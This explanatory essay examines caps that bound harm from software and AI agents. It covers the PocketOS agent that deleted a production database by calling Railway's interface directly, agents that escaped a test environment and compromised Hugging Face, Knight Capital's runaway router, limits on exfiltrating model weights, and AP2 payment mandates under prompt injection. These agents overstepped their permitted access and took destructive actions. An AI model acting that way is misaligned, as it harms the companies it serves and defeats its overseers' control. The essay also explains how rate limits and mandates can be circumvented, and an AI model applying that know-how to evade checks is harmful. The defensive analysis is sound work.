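The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes. Suppose one company in a thousand has left such a key where outsiders can reach it. A person who checks 20 companies a week has about a 2 per cent chance of finding a key that week. An equally skilled agent that checks 2,000 has about an 86 per cent chance.

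Halving the speed of an attacker's agent makes successful break-ins rarer, but each one does as much damage as before. The defender can't set that limit, because the agent belongs to the attacker. A company can limit how many requests its own systems accept, or it can delete the forgotten key, which works however fast the agent is. The NCSC favours basic measures like deleting the key and believes they would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It adds that the agents' searches are easy to detect, though later tools may be harder to detect.

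The finding that attackers use nothing new dates from November. In December the agency published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, so the finding may not last.

### Reach that grows from within

A robot arm cannot add to its own mass. It can pick up a load, but its designer knows the most that the gripper and motors can lift and can include that mass in the energy calculation. A software agent, by contrast, may expand what it can affect while it works.

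At PocketOS, the agent started with access to a project's files and a staging system. One of the files held a token that gave access to the company's whole Railway account. To find everything the agent could reach, an inspector would have had to list what it could open at the start, then add whatever could be opened with keys stored in the listed systems, and repeat until a round added nothing. The list can grow quickly. If each newly listed system holds keys to two more, one system becomes three after the first round of additions, seven after the second, and more than a thousand after the ninth.

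Copying an app can also extend an agent's reach. Anyone who copied an older Replit app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy used the same data. An agent experimenting on the copy could have altered the original's records. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

One could object that none of these agents widened its reach. The token was already in the file, and PocketOS had misjudged what its agent could do. This is a fair description of stray keys and shared databases, and it is encouraging because an inspector can search for them before the agent starts work.

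The objection is weaker when an agent gets through a barrier. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment meant to deny them internet access and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported the incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later examined it. Searching for stray keys would not be enough to predict this kind of reach, because it depends on flaws that the defenders have not found and on how good the agent is at finding them.

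Railway's newer connection for AI agents is meant to keep an agent's access fixed. The user selects which projects the agent may enter, and the tokens expire soon and are not stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot go rogue with this connection because it offers only a predefined set of tools. But the agent at PocketOS caused its damage by bypassing the intended tools and calling Railway's interface directly. A fixed set of tools limits an agent only if the agent cannot find a more powerful token elsewhere.

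### Accidents that did not happen

Both deletions became public because something had gone wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the case qualifies because the deletion directly harmed the company and its customers. If Railway had refused the agent's command, Crane would have had little to write about and there would have been no incident for the monitor to list. Such entries can also retain early accounts of events. This one records significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

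Accident reports cannot show how often caps work. Suppose agents at one group of companies attempt a hundred destructive commands and caps block 99 of them, while agents at a second group, which has no caps, attempt one destructive command and it succeeds. Both groups would have one accident on record.

Anthropic's study covers a known number of calls, but it did not measure how many of them caused harm or how many harmful actions the safeguards blocked. The approval figures come closest to such a measure. If users approved 93 per cent of requests, they withheld approval from about 7 per cent, but a user may turn down a harmless change because it isn't what they wanted. Users also interrupted Claude Code mostly for ordinary reasons like this. In 32 per cent of the interruptions that Claude classified, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent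 the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing how often their limits block an action. But the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with their developers, found that most developers share little about safety or their test results.

A single accident can still disprove a claim that a limit always holds. The deletion at SaaStr shows that an order in capital letters is not a hard cap. To estimate how often a real cap prevents harm, a company would have to log every command the cap blocked, and someone would have to work out what each command would have done.

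## Software limits that count money or bytes

Some software can do its worst harm only by moving a lot of money or data, and a program can count both. A stockbroker's trading program loses money only on shares it has bought or sold, and a thief who steals an AI model has to copy nearly all of its data. In such cases, a cap on dollars or bytes can limit harm almost as well as an energy limit does for a robot.

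### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty automated software, which used no AI, cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

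Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old routine in the router, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was complete.

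In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. While looking for the cause, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too. Before the market opened, Knight's system had emailed staff 97 error messages that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

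### Blocking an order before it reaches the market

A rule that could have contained the loss already existed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, for example because they are the wrong size or duplicate earlier ones.

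A program can enforce a capital threshold by letting an order through only if

value of shares held + value of orders still open + value of the new order ≤ threshold.

Open orders have to count toward the threshold, because a fast program can send thousands before the first one results in a trade. Suppose the threshold is $2 million, and a firm has $1.5 million of shares and $400,000 of open orders. The check would block a new order for $200,000. A check that left out open orders would allow it and many more like it.

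Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count open orders. It had no firm-wide threshold that could stop the router automatically. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, which was also not connected to the router. Staff were supposed to monitor positions on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC notes that one of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, a kind of control the router lacked.

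We can estimate how much Knight would have lost with such a control. Its unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, and it lost about seven cents on each dollar. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second. A cap at that level would have reduced the loss to about $140,000. A firm-wide threshold would have to be much higher to allow normal business, but even one of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of around $14 million.

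The cap limits losses on purchases more firmly than losses on sales. A firm can't lose more than it paid for the shares it bought, but if it sold shares it doesn't own, it may have to buy them back at any price. The cap also protects the firm better than it protects other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent, so some people paid too much and others got a bargain.

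Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only a repeat of the same problem. A cap on the firm's total position would have applied to both faults.

The rule did not protect Knight. The firm reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but did not consider that the router might malfunction. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule also leaves each broker to choose an appropriate threshold.

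### Stopping the whole market

Stock exchanges also limit the speed of a crash. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Trading stops again at 13 per cent and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The exchanges adopted the first version of this rule after the crash of October 1987. A halt gives people time to check prices and find money, but it doesn't cap how much anyone can lose once trading resumes.

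The evidence on whether halts help is mixed. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and on three of them the index closed lower than it had been at the halt. It might have fallen further without the halt, but nobody can observe that. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt stopped trading, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. If the critics were right, a limit that everyone can see approaching may speed up the behaviour it is meant to slow.

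A check to stop a failure like Knight's has to apply to the firm's own orders. A market-wide halt could not have helped, because Knight's router was buying some shares and selling others, and the market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger one.

### Data that takes days to steal

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company protects the weights of its more capable models. One measure, which Anthropic calls preliminary and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can also detect and block unusually heavy traffic.

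The limit protects the weights because they are so large. If they take up a terabyte (a million megabytes) and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief needs a million seconds, about 11.6 days, to send them out. If the defenders notice after one day, the thief has less than 9 per cent of the weights, which are probably of little use without the rest. A thief who uses only a hundredth of the permitted rate to avoid attention needs more than three years, by which time the model may be obsolete.

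A 20-byte password passes through the same limit in 20 millionths of a second.

The 11.6-day estimate depends on several assumptions. A thief might cut the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which would lose some quality but reduce the time to about three days. If ten outgoing connections each had a separate limit, using them all at once would reduce it to a little over one day, so the limit has to cover their total. It also has to cover every copy of the weights. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security, but the controls it lists for them do not specifically mention limits on outgoing data.

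The limit must also leave room for useful traffic. If a model sends each user 100 short pieces of text a second, of about four bytes each, a megabyte per second is enough for 2,500 users at once. A company with millions of users needs a much higher limit, and a thief could try to hide stolen data in that traffic.

In 2025 Anthropic expected that it would take time to lower the limits enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of the company's system would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The security standard that these measures serve is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but it does not cover states that target the company specifically or insiders with continuing access to the weights.

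### The smallest amount that does the harm

The difference between the weights and the password suggests a general test for any cap. Let m be the smallest amount of the capped quantity that can cause a particular harm. A cap below m prevents that harm, whatever the software is trying to do. A rate limit r prevents it only if somebody notices and intervenes within a time D, such that

r × D < m.

At a megabyte per second, a defender's response time D can be as long as 11.6 days and still protect the weights, but no defender can respond fast enough to protect the password.

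| Harm | What the cap counts | Smallest amount that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain from a brief, blunt blow to the forearm | Joules absorbed by the tissue | 1.28 |
| Loss of $1 million on purchased shares | Dollars spent | 1 million |
| Theft of a one-terabyte model | Bytes sent | About a trillion |
| Theft of a password | Bytes sent | 20 |
| Deletion of a database | Commands | 1 |

A cap fails when a small amount of the capped quantity can trigger a lot of damage. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, so a cap on the number of commands would have prevented the loss only if it allowed none, and an agent that can't send commands is useless. Energy limits on robots have the same weakness. An arm well within its limit can push the start button of a hydraulic press, and the press then supplies the force that crushes someone's hand. The limit works for collisions because the energy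 that does the damage has to come from the arm itself.

Many kinds of data are larger than a password but smaller than a model's weights. A file on ten million customers, at 100 bytes each, is a gigabyte and takes about 17 minutes to leave at a megabyte per second. Each record harms somebody as soon as it leaves, so the limit determines how many people are affected before the defenders respond. At a megabyte per second, that is 10,000 people every second. If the defenders take a minute to respond, keeping the leak below 1,000 people requires a limit under 1,700 bytes per second, which is too slow for most office work.

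Designers can sometimes make the small trigger harmless. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A stolen password alone is not enough to get access. These controls restrict what the thief can reach, however few bytes the password contains.

### Spending limits for purchasing agents

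A spending limit should suit a purchasing agent well, since the agent's most obvious harm is spending too much. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out how an agent can pay for things while its user is away. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

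The user approves a signed authorisation, called an open mandate, that lists the conditions for a purchase. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that specific purchase. The company that supplies the payment details compares the two mandates before releasing the details, and the shop checks the order against the user's conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking, because a language model could be persuaded to make an exception.

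AP2 applies the reasoning behind a robot's energy limit to money. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or message. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and states that the checks keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly.

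Whether the bound holds depends on which conditions the user sets. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an amount range applies to each payment, while a budget applies to the total when an agent may use the same mandate repeatedly. The budget check adds the new payment to what the agent has already spent under the mandate. With a budget of $1,000 and $850 already spent, it allows a payment of $150 and refuses one of $200. Somebody has to keep the running total, and if two payments of $150 are checked at the same moment, both could be approved unless the check reserves the first amount before considering the second.

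A mandate for a single purchase has a weaker defence. Suppose a user wants one pair of shoes and allows a payment of up to $200 at any of five shops. A hijacked agent orders a pair from each shop at once. Each payment is within the limit, but together they could total $1,000. AP2 forbids this, but it lets payment companies choose whether to reject the extra payments. The protection therefore depends partly on the agent obeying the rule, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies could prevent this by refusing to accept a single-purchase mandate more than once.

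Ten mandates with a budget of $1,000 each allow $10,000 of spending, a total that no single mandate records, so the user also needs a limit on the account. AP2 does not currently cover the passing of mandates from one agent to another.

Software can also misread a limit's unit. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, and in one of its examples a $200 limit appears as 20000. Another example on the same page gives the maximum as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read the first figure as dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount. A robot's builder could make a similar mistake with joules, but would probably find it when measuring a collision.

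Card companies offer simpler versions of these limits. In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents. The owner can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval for each purchase, and the card keeps a record of what the owner authorised. The cap limits the size of a loss, but according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), Mastercard did not specify who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions.

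These limits have had little use so far. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that people have begun to shop with AI but not yet to pay through it. In a survey that Sataua cites, only 7 per cent of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance.

An agent can also do the wrong thing for very little money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that finds a cheaper quote and switches suppliers stays within the card's limit but exceeds its authority. A list of permitted sellers, which both AP2 and Mastercard allow, would prevent the switch.
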